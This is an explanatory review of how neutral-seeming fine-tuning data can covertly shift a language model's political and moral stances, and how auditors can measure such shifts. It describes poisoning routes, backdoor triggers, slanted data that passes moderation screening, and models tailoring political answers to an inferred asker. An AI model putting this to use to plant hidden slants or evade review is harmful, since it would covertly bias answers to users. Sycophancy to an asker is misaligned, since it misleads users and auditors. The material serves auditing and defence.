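# Covert value shifts from neutral-looking fine-tuning data: how they arise and how to audit for them

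## What a covert value shift is and what an audit has to settle

A covert value shift is a lasting change in a language model's political or moral positions caused by training examples in which a reader would find no political or moral opinion. It can arise during fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset to adapt its behaviour. An attacker may plant such a shift, or a developer may cause one without noticing.

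In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 questions about economics. The answers were dry, technical and factually defensible, named no party or politician, and passed OpenAI's moderation screening, but they consistently leaned towards free markets. After training, the model's answers moved to the right on subjects the data did not cover, such as criminal justice and the environment. Its score on a standard test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original. A reviewer who had approved the dataset would have found no reason to reject it after rereading it.

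### How training changes a model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Billions of adjustable numbers called weights determine these probabilities. Developers first set the weights by pre-training the model on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant.

One method of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. It uses pairs of a prompt x and an answer y that somebody wants the model to give, and it adjusts the weights so as to lower the quantity

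L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. In words, each token of the wanted answer becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula mentions a topic. The same weights produce answers about tax and answers about prisons, so an adjustment that makes certain answers about tax more probable can move the answers about prisons too.

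In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of answers like the chosen one relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a separate model that learns to score answers as the judges would, while direct preference optimisation trains on the pairs directly. A slant in preference data can lie entirely in which answers were chosen, even when neither answer in a pair is objectionable. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts all of this as fine-tuning, along with methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter.

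A system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The default one for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." A system prompt can change a model's answers a great deal, but unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't alter the model's weights, so the change ends when the operator deletes the prompt.

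### Stances, and what makes a shift covert

A model's stance on an issue such as immigration is the position it takes over many prompts and repeated answers. The term implies nothing about belief or conviction. A single answer is poor evidence of a stance because irrelevant context and the wording of the prompt can change it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added emotionally charged images and stories with no bearing on the question to existing tests of moral judgement. In some cases the judgements moved by 30% or more, even in morally clear scenarios. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that prompt wording and fine-tuning both change a model's score on that political questionnaire, and that the effect of each depends on the other.

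Graham and colleagues turn this into a number. A judge, itself a language model, gives every answer a lean score from 0 to 1 between two opposed positions. For a prompt p the shift is

Δ(p) = (mean score after fine-tuning) − (mean score before),

with each mean taken over repeated answers to that prompt. Averaging over the prompts on a topic gives the shift for the topic.

A value shift is covert if a person or program reading the training examples one by one would not notice the slant. Whether the slant is noticed depends on the reader. An economist who read all 200 answers from the opening case in one sitting would probably recognise a school of thought, whereas a moderation filter would flag nothing because it checks for abuse. The term "covert" does not imply that anyone hid the slant.

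Datasets fall into five grades by how much opinion a careful reader could notice in them, from most to least.

1. Open political opinion. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned two models on left- or right-leaning answers about one topic, such as immigration, and found them leaning the same way on others, such as guns. A hundred question-and-answer pairs were enough. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models towards five positions, from progressive left to conservative right.
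2. Narrow technical views. The economics answers of the opening case belong here: each is a position that a professional could defend within the subject.
3. Tastes and facts. Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned models on musical preferences, country music in one dataset and pop, indie and hip-hop in another, and political answers moved in matching directions.
4. Bare lists and associations. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used about a hundred exchanges, each a question about a favourite sports team and the name of a team. The model's answers on abortion, gun rights and immigration enforcement changed, though in no clear partisan direction.
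5. Sequences with no relevant meaning. In the effect known as subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the lists picks up the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly with a fondness for particular animals, and found that it largely vanishes when the system prompt at testing differs from the one in training.

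Reading the data helps less for cases further down this list. The evidence for a predictable political effect also gets weaker. Terry's sports fans shifted in no consistent direction, and the animal preferences were not political.

### Who could supply such data, and to what end

Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate these firms. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the public web.

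Public datasets are the better-documented route. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined ten popular collections and described two ways to guarantee that malicious examples end up in such data, but reported that no real attack of this kind had come to light by then. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied comment sections on ordinary web pages and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment would reach a finished pre-training corpus. Spread over the web, that exceeds Wikipedia's share of one such corpus. Later instruction training removed much of the effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and under 15% in the larger ones.

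Fine-tuning data enters later than pre-training data, so less training follows to dilute its influence. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) judge attacks at this stage more potent but arguably less practical, because developers often check these smaller datasets by hand. But manual checks work only if reviewers can see something wrong with the data, which they can't when the data is covert.

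Slanted data can also come from a customer of a fine-tuning service, who uploads data and receives a tuned version of a commercial model. The main obstacle is then the provider's moderation screening, which the economics answers passed. Other models also now generate a good deal of training data, so a teacher model's slant could enter a dataset even if no human wrote anything slanted. Li and colleagues add the case of a published adapter that others download and merge into their own models, possibly without ever seeing any training data.

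Zhang and colleagues mention promoting a product and planting factual errors as motives. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to reach a model's users by making it produce particular claims, narratives or recommendations. Chen and colleagues worry about influence on public opinion. A covert shift would suit that purpose best, since it could bias answers on subjects that nobody thought to check.

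The same shift can happen by accident. Chen and colleagues note that the people who write or label training examples may project their own politics onto them. A company may fine-tune a model on its personnel policy or its investment advice, wanting only good answers on those subjects, and Graham and colleagues found political shifts after training on both kinds of data. Li and colleagues report that purely benign examples can weaken a model's safety training. Because the supplier's motive is not in the text used for training, identical data under identical settings will push the weights the same way whatever the supplier intended.

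### What research on data poisoning established

Most of the concepts used to study tampered data come from research on attacks. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces poisoning of deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment in which researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images, so that an image classifier would misread signs with a sticker. The sticker is a trigger, a feature of the input that activates a planted behaviour. A behaviour that depends on a trigger is called a backdoor. Early attacks on language models used odd strings such as "cf" as triggers, and later ones used subtler cues such as sentence syntax.

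Some attacks need no trigger. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poison, and tested four attacks. Three were backdoors. The fourth, "belief manipulation", used dialogues in which the assistant always preferred one product to another or always gave the same false fact, and it worked on anyone who asked about the subject. It survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training, as did two of the three backdoors. But its payload, the content that the attacker wants in the output, was overt, since anyone who opened the poisoned documents could read it.

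Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had usually assumed that an attack needed a fixed percentage, which would soon become an impractical amount of text as corpora grew. The team pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough to implant the backdoor at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amount to 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000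 made little difference.

This is a strong result about simple backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and whether backdoors from pre-training outlast realistic post-training. The figure of 250 also may not apply to value shifts, because the proportion of poisoned data matters for some kinds of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured untargeted damage, meaning how much worse a model predicts clean text after training on partly corrupted data. In their experiments, the damage Δ grew with the poisoned share ε roughly as Δ ≈ C·εᵃ. A value shift has a direction, as a backdoor does, but spreads over many topics, as general damage does, so neither result establishes how many examples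 it takes. Having fewer than 250 suspicious examples does not make a dataset safe, since Chen and colleagues shifted a model's political leanings with 100.

### How a shift without trigger or payload differs

A backdoor ties one feature of the input, the trigger, to one kind of output, the payload, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Anyone who finds the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor with a few prompts. If there is no trigger, an auditor can still search for the payload. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this by taking the tasks on which a fine-tuned model has diverged most from the original and looking for words and phrases that recur in its answers but never occur in the original's. It classifies the model as poisoned if such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers on at least one task.

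A rightward shift on criminal justice may not leave any such phrase. Any single answer could have come from the original model on another attempt, and only the average has moved. The shift is no easier to find in the training data. Fendley and colleagues use "clean label" for attacks in which every altered example still has a label that a human would judge correct, but nobody altered anything in the economics dataset. Its slant comes from the selection as a whole, so there is no original version to compare it with and no handful of bad rows to delete.

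A value shift that does not depend on a trigger is in one respect easier to audit for, because the auditor can detect it by asking enough questions on the right topics, without having to guess a secret phrase. The hard part is knowing which topics those are and telling a real shift from noise.

### What an auditor has in hand, and what to settle

Some auditors have only the dataset. They can read it, search it and run classifiers over it before anyone spends money on training. But the effect of an example depends on what else is in the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little or no effect by themselves can create a backdoor when mixed with similar clean examples, so a verdict on one file may not hold for the mixture.

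Other auditors get no data and can only send queries. Sun and colleagues describe a realistic version of this setting, in which the auditor can query both the original and the fine-tuned model and see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but has no access to the weights, the training data or a clean model for comparison. Without access to the original, an auditor can describe a model's current values but can't tell whether fine-tuning changed them.

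Full weights let the auditor inspect the model's internal activity and train the model further, but more access doesn't always improve detection. Sun and colleagues were no better at finding the poisoned task when they used internal activity than when they used outputs alone.

A clean control model, trained in the same way on matching data without the suspected slant, is perhaps the most useful thing an auditor can have, and the rarest. Terry's experiment shows why a comparison model helps. It used two fine-tuned models, one trained to favour sports teams from the American South and the other to favour teams from coastal states. If there had been only the Southern model, its stronger support for gun rights and its occasional very low ratings for gay marriage would have looked like Southern politics picked up from the preference for Southern teams. The coastal model changed in much the same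 way, which counts against that explanation.

With whatever access there is, an audit has four questions to settle.

1. Did stances move? This takes the same prompts, put repeatedly to the model before and after fine-tuning, and a difference larger than the ordinary scatter of answers.
2. How far did they move? The answer needs a size on a stated scale and a list of the topics affected, including topics absent from the training data. A small shift across twenty subjects and a large one on a single subject call for different responses.
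3. Because of what? The content of the data is only one candidate. Terry suggests that the sports models may simply have learned to voice opinions where the original declined to, and that some of the spread in their answers may be incoherence. Tone, the training procedure and other datasets in the mixture are candidates too, and a control model is the most direct way to separate them.
4. Was it intended? Measurements on the model cannot settle this, because an accident and an attack can leave the same weights behind. The evidence has to come from outside the model: who assembled the data, under what instructions, what they left out, and whether they had tested its effect before handing it over.

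## Whether words without opinions can carry values

Fine-tuning data that expresses no opinions, such as a file of favourite sports teams or dry answers about tax, might still change a model's stance. An auditor may doubt this, because it isn't obvious where the new stance would come from. The idea is less strange given that psychologists and survey researchers have for decades changed people's answers with wording and cues that argue for nothing. Their research also includes a well-known failure, which matters here because researchers who study models have borrowed its vocabulary.

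People often confuse framing, priming and learned association. Framing is the effect of how a question describes a choice. Priming is the effect of something a person encountered shortly before answering. A learned association is a lasting link between words, or between a word and an attitude, that builds up through repeated exposure. Of the three, learned association is the closest human counterpart to a value shift, because framing and priming act while a person is answering and need not have a lasting effect.

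### The same choice in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option.

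Saving 200 out of 600 people and losing 400 out of 600 are the same outcome, and the gamble is also the same in both versions. Neither version contains an argument for caution or boldness. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses, so the description of the outcomes affects the choice. The Many Labs project, reported by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and this was one of the ten that replicated consistently.

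The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, provides an example closer to politics than the imaginary epidemic. Respondents say whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. Since 1984, random parts of the sample have heard different names for the same item, such as "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, pooled 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents. The share who answered "too little" was 43.7 percentage points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor", and the gap exceeded 38 points in every survey.

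An earlier article by Smith, *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), examined why the two wordings drew different answers. One theory was that "welfare" was a code word for race, but racial attitudes were about equally related to answers under both wordings. But people who opposed more spending on welfare tended to find their own taxes too high, while people who opposed more assistance to the poor were, if anything, slightly less likely to. Smith concluded that "welfare" also brings waste and bureaucracy to mind.

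The respondents may have been answering somewhat different questions, so this isn't framing in the strict sense of the disease problem, where the options are logically identical. That makes the result more interesting for an auditor, because a single ordinary word brought a set of political associations with it, without any argument.

Most changes of wording have no such effect, and it is hard to tell from reading alone which ones will. Replacing "space exploration program" with "space exploration" moved the answers by 0.1 points in Smith's pooled data. Answers about "foreign aid" and "assistance to other countries" differed by less than one point. When YouGov asked half its respondents questions about "government welfare" and the other half the same questions about "government assistance", the answers did not differ significantly.

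### Priming, and a flag that failed to replicate

In semantic priming, people recognise a word faster when it comes just after a related one, such as "butter" after "bread". Meyer and Schvaneveldt reported such an effect in 1971, and many laboratories have found it since. The effect is on recognition speed and reveals little about people's beliefs.

Carter, Ferguson and Hassin made a much bolder claim in *A Single Exposure to the American Flag Shifts Support Toward Republicanism* (2011), that slight cues can change political attitudes. Their first experiment was an online survey of 396 participants during the 2008 presidential election. Some participants saw a flag in the corner of the survey, while the control group saw nothing there (design quoted in Improbable Research's *Psychology discovery*, 2013). The team reported that one exposure to the flag moved voting intentions, beliefs and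 actual votes towards the Republicans, with effects up to eight months later. In a second experiment, participants estimated the time of day in four photographs, then answered eight questions on issues such as abortion and gun control. For half of the participants, two of the photographs showed a flag, and this group gave more conservative answers.

Many Labs repeated the second experiment with the original photographs and found no effect. Participants saw the flag photographs and the disease problem in the same short session, and the disease problem produced its expected effect, so careless administration is a poor explanation for the failure. The original researchers later pooled every study from their own laboratories, published or not, with 9,656 participants (Carter, Pandey and colleagues, 2020). They still found a conservative shift overall, but it had declined over the years. *Has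 the Effect of the American Flag on Political Attitudes Declined* lists false positives among the plausible explanations.

The word "priming" now appears in research on language models, and it can make a weak claim look strong. When someone reports that a text "primed" a model, an auditor should check what changed. If a related word became more probable, the finding resembles semantic priming. A claim that the model's stance changed across many questions needs separate evidence, preferably from more than one model and with a control text. The failure of the flag study doesn't show that models are immune, because it concerns people who glanced at a photograph, and fine-tuning does something quite different to a model.

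### Associations in ordinary text

Neutral words can carry values into a model only if the text that models learn from connects those words with something that isn't neutral. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures such connections.

Caliskan and colleagues modelled their test on a psychological one, the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are quicker when flowers go with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Text has no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they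 are, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction.

The test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B),

and the effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words).

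In a small example with invented numbers, let X be "rose" and "daisy", Y "wasp" and "maggot", A "love" and "peace", and B "filth" and "poison".

| Word | Mean cosine with "love", "peace" | Mean cosine with "filth", "poison" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| daisy | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| maggot | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.40. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.21, so d is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. The test checks whether chance could produce this result by shuffling the target words into new pairs of equal sets and counting how often the difference is larger. Four words can be split in only six ways, which is too few to rule out chance.

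The real test used 25 flowers, 25 insects and 25 words for each attribute, with embeddings that other researchers had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. The effect size was d = 1.50, and fewer than one in ten million random shuffles would produce such a result. Caliskan and colleagues recovered every association they tested, including that of female names with family and male names with careers (d = 1.81). In a related test of 50 occupation names, each name's closeness to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job. "Nurse" and "carpenter" express no opinion about men and women, but the way web text uses them reflects how many women do each job.

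*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. The test's effect sizes also can't be compared with those from studies of people, because the "subjects" here are words. An embedding of this type gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a modern language model computes a new representation in every context. The test establishes that ordinary text contains these associations for a model to learn, but not whether a given chatbot will act on them.

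### Why a taste is evidence of a politics

Flowers and occupations differ from sports teams and songs. The datasets that most puzzle reviewers contain tastes, and a taste can indicate a political leaning only if people who share it also tend to share political views.

In *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) asked why Americans' tastes and politics go together. Demographic differences such as age or education could not alone explain most of the lifestyle differences between liberals and conservatives. The researchers proposed a combination of homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, and influence, which makes associates more alike. Suppose liberals are very slightly fonder of some drink. Because they spend their time mostly with other liberals and pick up one another's habits, the drink spreads faster among them, and the shared habit gives them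 another reason to mix with the same people. In computer simulations, this loop turned very small initial affinities into something like the familiar stereotypes.

According to an NYU Center for Data Science report of a talk, Macy has also criticised the usual survey models for treating respondents as independent of one another. If people copy their friends, a thousand respondents provide fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence about why certain tastes and political views go together.

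*The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* (Political Science Now, 2018) summarises a later study in which attitudes to globalisation explained the link between liberalism and latte drinking, since conservatives tended to avoid foreign-sounding products. Local availability, income and being female also predicted latte drinking, but none of them accounted for the link. If that is typical, a thoughtful reader could sometimes guess which way a taste leans. But if tastes become political mainly through the loop of friendship and imitation, the direction may be close to arbitrary, and a reader could not work it out by thinking about the taste.

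On either account the correlation is usable evidence. Suppose that a population has as many liberals as conservatives, and that 60% of the conservatives and 40% of the liberals like a certain kind of music. A fan of that music is then conservative with probability

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

That is a weak hint, but even weak hints about the writer help a model predict what people write, provided that the correlation shows up in text as well as in surveys. A fine-tuning dataset may contain hundreds of hints that lean the same way, and the log-linear account of how faint signals add up starts from this possibility. This explanation would fit the political shifts that Graham and colleagues found after training on musical tastes. It fits less well with Terry's models, where Southern and coastal teams produced much the same changes.

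### Irrelevant text in a prompt

In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) tested models directly by putting the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each of the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. Six of the articles were about everyday objects such as a table or a cup, six were about kinds of music, and six were about American presidents. They tried each article with 40 combinations of question wording and instructions to take a side, so that they would not mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of the article. A second model classified the written answers and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample.

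The main results come from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, altered to rarely refuse to answer. The paragraph about tables moved its economic score 1.19 points to the right, and the one about bottles moved it 1.07. Gospel music moved the social score 1.46 points in the authoritarian direction, while jazz, reggae and hip-hop had no significant effect. The paragraph about Donald Trump moved the economic score by 5.25 points. For scale, the Political Compass organisation put Trump and Joe Biden about one economic point apart in 2020.

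All six objects moved the economic score to the right, by 0.9 points on average. Objects such as a table, a bottle and a cup have no obvious politics in common, so the more likely cause is simply having an encyclopaedia paragraph before the question. The experiment didn't include meaningless text of similar length to check this, but the objects can serve as a rough baseline for the music results. Gospel scored a full point above the average object on the social scale. Jazz and hip-hop, which had seemed to have no effect, scored nearly a point to the left of the objects on the economic scale. All of these paragraphs had the same form, so the differences between them probably come from their content.

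The answers suggest that this can happen when the model takes on a persona or theme from the paragraph in its prompt. It sometimes wrote as a "metalhead" after the paragraph on heavy metal, and its answers after the reggae paragraph could turn to Jamaica's social struggles. It also sometimes wrote as a sink. In the Mistral models, paragraphs about objects had little effect, though some kinds of music still did. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the sizes of these shifts don't indicate how much a current commercial model would shift. The direction of the finding agrees with the work on morally irrelevant distractors.

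### When the text goes into the weights

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when a model is trained on a text rather than given it in a prompt. They prepared 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords naming a colour, a place, a job or a food. They added one text at a time to a model's ordinary training, usually for 20 to 40 consecutive updates, and then gave the model unrelated sentences to complete.

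In one text, about hurricanes, the closing words linked the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also offered vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin. The team measured this spread with a priming score,

S = mean over test sentences of [P_after(keyword | sentence) / P_before(keyword | sentence)],

where P is the probability that the model gives to the keyword as the next word. A score of 1 means no change. Because the score is a ratio, it can be large while the behaviour hardly alters: a word that rises from one chance in 100,000 to one in 1,000 scores 100, and the model will still almost never produce it.

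More surprising keywords spread further. Training usually made a keyword spread if the model had given it a probability below about one in 1,000 in its original text, and had little effect above that threshold. The pattern appeared in three families of models. It was visible after only three presentations of a text, even with 20 updates between presentations. But "vermilion" turned up mostly in sentences about colours, and much less in sentences about countries or jobs.

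Sun and colleagues also found two ways to reduce the spread. Rewriting a text so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising word cut the priming score by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and about 50% in two other models. Discarding the largest 8% of the changes to the weights cut the score by 96% in PaLM 2. The models still learned the original text in both cases. The team acknowledges that the mechanism is unclear. In PaLM 2, spread grew along with memorisation of the text, but in the Llama and Gemma models it did not.

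This is good evidence that a model can carry material from a training text into unrelated contexts. It is indirect evidence about values, because the score tracks a single word that mostly stayed within its theme, whereas a shift from economics to criminal justice crosses themes. The rule about surprise may not transfer to values either. Dry professional answers about economics are unlikely to contain many words that surprise a model, yet Graham and colleagues saw a wide shift after training on such answers. An auditor who cleared a dataset because nothing in it was surprising would be relying on a result about keywords.

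### Where the comparison with people holds and fails

The comparison between people and models works best for learned associations. Both learn from much the same language, and using only text, Caliskan and colleagues recovered the associations that psychologists had measured in people.

The comparison with framing and priming fails on duration. A frame lasts as long as the question, and a semantic prime wears off quickly. An effect eight months after seeing a flag would have been exceptional, and Many Labs could not find even an immediate one. For a model, the closest equivalent to a prime is text in a prompt. A weight update persists and affects the answers to every later user, including those whose questions are unrelated to the training text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft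 of the work on embeddings, warns that operators often switch learning off once a product is in use, so an initial bias can persist for years without anyone checking it again. More training may reduce a shift, but the DeepMind team tested its models immediately after training, so its experiments can't show how quickly this happens.

People can also overrule their associations to some extent. The same draft cites a laboratory study in which implicit bias scores did not predict how cooperatively people behaved. Whether a model has a comparable ability depends on its training, and fine-tuning that adds an association may also weaken that ability.

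However, models are much easier to experiment on than people. A person who has answered the disease problem in one wording cannot answer the other without being influenced by the first, so psychologists have to compare separate groups and recruit enough people to average out the differences between them. Each new conversation with a model starts with no memory of earlier ones, so an auditor can test the same model on both wordings as often as the budget allows.

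## Measuring a model's political and moral stances before and after training

An auditor detects a value shift by asking a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers. Scores on political tests also change for reasons unrelated to values, such as the order of the answer options or a hint about who is asking, so a good procedure separates these effects from changes in values.

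### The procedure

The auditor should finalize the questions before training starts, or at least before seeing any of the trained model's answers. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to keep the questions that drew striking answers, and almost any model will give a few striking answers to a long enough list. The auditor should also decide in advance which measure will be used to judge whether the model's stances shifted, such as the average shift across all the political questions.

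The questions should cover much more than the subject of the training data. For their economics datasets, Graham and colleagues tested ten ideological topics, including criminal justice, health and history before 1900, and eight everyday topics, such as food and leisure. They acknowledge that such a list cannot reveal shifts on topics nobody thought to include.

Some of the questions should have no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. If the answers to these move as much as the political ones, training has probably changed something general, such as the model's style. Graham and colleagues used 46 of these control questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, their left-leaning economics model moved by 0.05 on the controls and about 0.20 on the ideological topics. But a question that is neutral on one scale may not be neutral on another. When the team scored answers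 to the same control questions from scientific to credulous, a model trained on accurate food-safety advice in the tone of a wellness magazine moved by 0.27.

The prompts should also keep the apparent identity of the asker constant. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 strongly partisan survey questions to six models. When the prompt did not identify the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%, perhaps because the models already treated an unidentified asker as a progressive Democrat. On a smaller set of questions, the models guessed 75% of the time that an unidentified asker wanted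 the Democratic answer. Fine-tuning could therefore change a score by changing how much a model adapts its answers to the asker. An auditor can check this by running the questions under two or three stated identities, both before and after training.

Because a model's answers are partly random, the auditor needs to ask each question several times, preferably in different wordings. The auditor then compares the trained model with both the original and a control model trained on clean data, since any training on the same subject in the same style might have some effect. Graham and colleagues trained one model on balanced answers to their economics questions, and it also moved right, by 0.05 on average. The right-leaning model moved by 0.20, so only about 0.15 is attributable to the slant.

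### The lean score and the shift

The shift on a prompt, Δ(p), is the mean lean score after training minus the mean before. On the political scale of Graham and colleagues, 0 is strongly right-leaning, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is strongly left-leaning. For a scale k and a topic with n prompts, the shift on the topic is

Δ̄ₖ = (1/n) Σ Δₖ(p).

Suppose five answers to a question about prison sentences score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 before training, and 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 afterwards. The mean falls from 0.60 to 0.40, so the shift on this question is −0.20, a move to the right.

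A shift is defined only relative to a chosen scale, which the subscript k identifies. A model that becomes much more likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save five might show no shift on a left-right political scale, so an auditor who cares about that change has to define a scale for it.

### What each instrument misses

In a forced-choice test, the model picks one of two prepared answers and a simple program counts the picks, so no judge is needed. However, many models favour an option because of its position. Graham and colleagues wrote 159 such questions and at first always listed the right-leaning option first. The original GPT-4.1 already tended to pick the first option, and training on right-leaning economics made this tendency much stronger, so subtracting the original model's score did not remove the bias. With the fixed order, the share of left-leaning picks seemed to fall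 by 0.38. When the team averaged results from both orders, the fall was 0.27.

Forced choice can also produce positions that users would rarely encounter. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, October 2026) describes a test in which researchers at the design studio Convovo made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American election races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican 92% of the time. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) gives this objection some support. In that study, 160 users asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

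Open answers are closer to ordinary use, and they can reveal a slant in emphasis. The Princeton researchers behind the ChatGPT test found most of the slant there. Researchers can also collect open answers on a large scale. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues in Swedish politics. It classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions. But open answers need scoring, usually by a judge model, and the scores depend on that judge and its instructions. Some commercial models also avoid overt political questions. *PoliticsBench*, a test from March 2026, uses role-play over several turns to get past this avoidance.

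Survey questions let an auditor compare a model's answers with people's. OpinionsQA consists of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, the auditor compares the model's probabilities for the options with the shares of Democrats and Republicans who chose them. The distance between the model and each group is the amount of probability that would have to move along the ordered options to make the two match, multiplied by how far it would move. Subtracting the model's closeness to Republicans from its closeness to Democrats gives a single partisan score. OpinionsQA covers only what Pew asked, which leaves out most matters of taste, and it reflects American politics at the time of the surveys. For Germany, Graham and colleagues used the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting-advice tool that compares answers on 38 policy statements with the parties' positions.

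In a moral dilemma, the model has to choose between options that are each morally objectionable in some way, such as breaking a promise or letting somebody come to harm. Dilemmas can expose changes that do not fit on a left–right scale. But a choice does not reveal the reason for it, and well-known dilemmas probably appear in the training text with standard answers. The distractor experiments also showed that morally irrelevant details can change a model's choices. An auditor should therefore vary the incidental details of each dilemma and collect the model's reasons as well as its choices.

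Asking a model to describe its own politics is no substitute for any of these. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models answered in much the same way by default as when told to be centrist, but their answers to individual statements placed them on the libertarian left.

Graham and colleagues applied several instruments to the same fine-tuned models. The table shows how far each model moved to the right relative to the original GPT-4.1. The two right-leaning datasets contain the same arguments in different tones.

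| Instrument | Right-leaning, academic tone | Right-leaning, chat tone | Balanced, academic tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers, scored by a judge (0 to 1) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Forced choice, both orders (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
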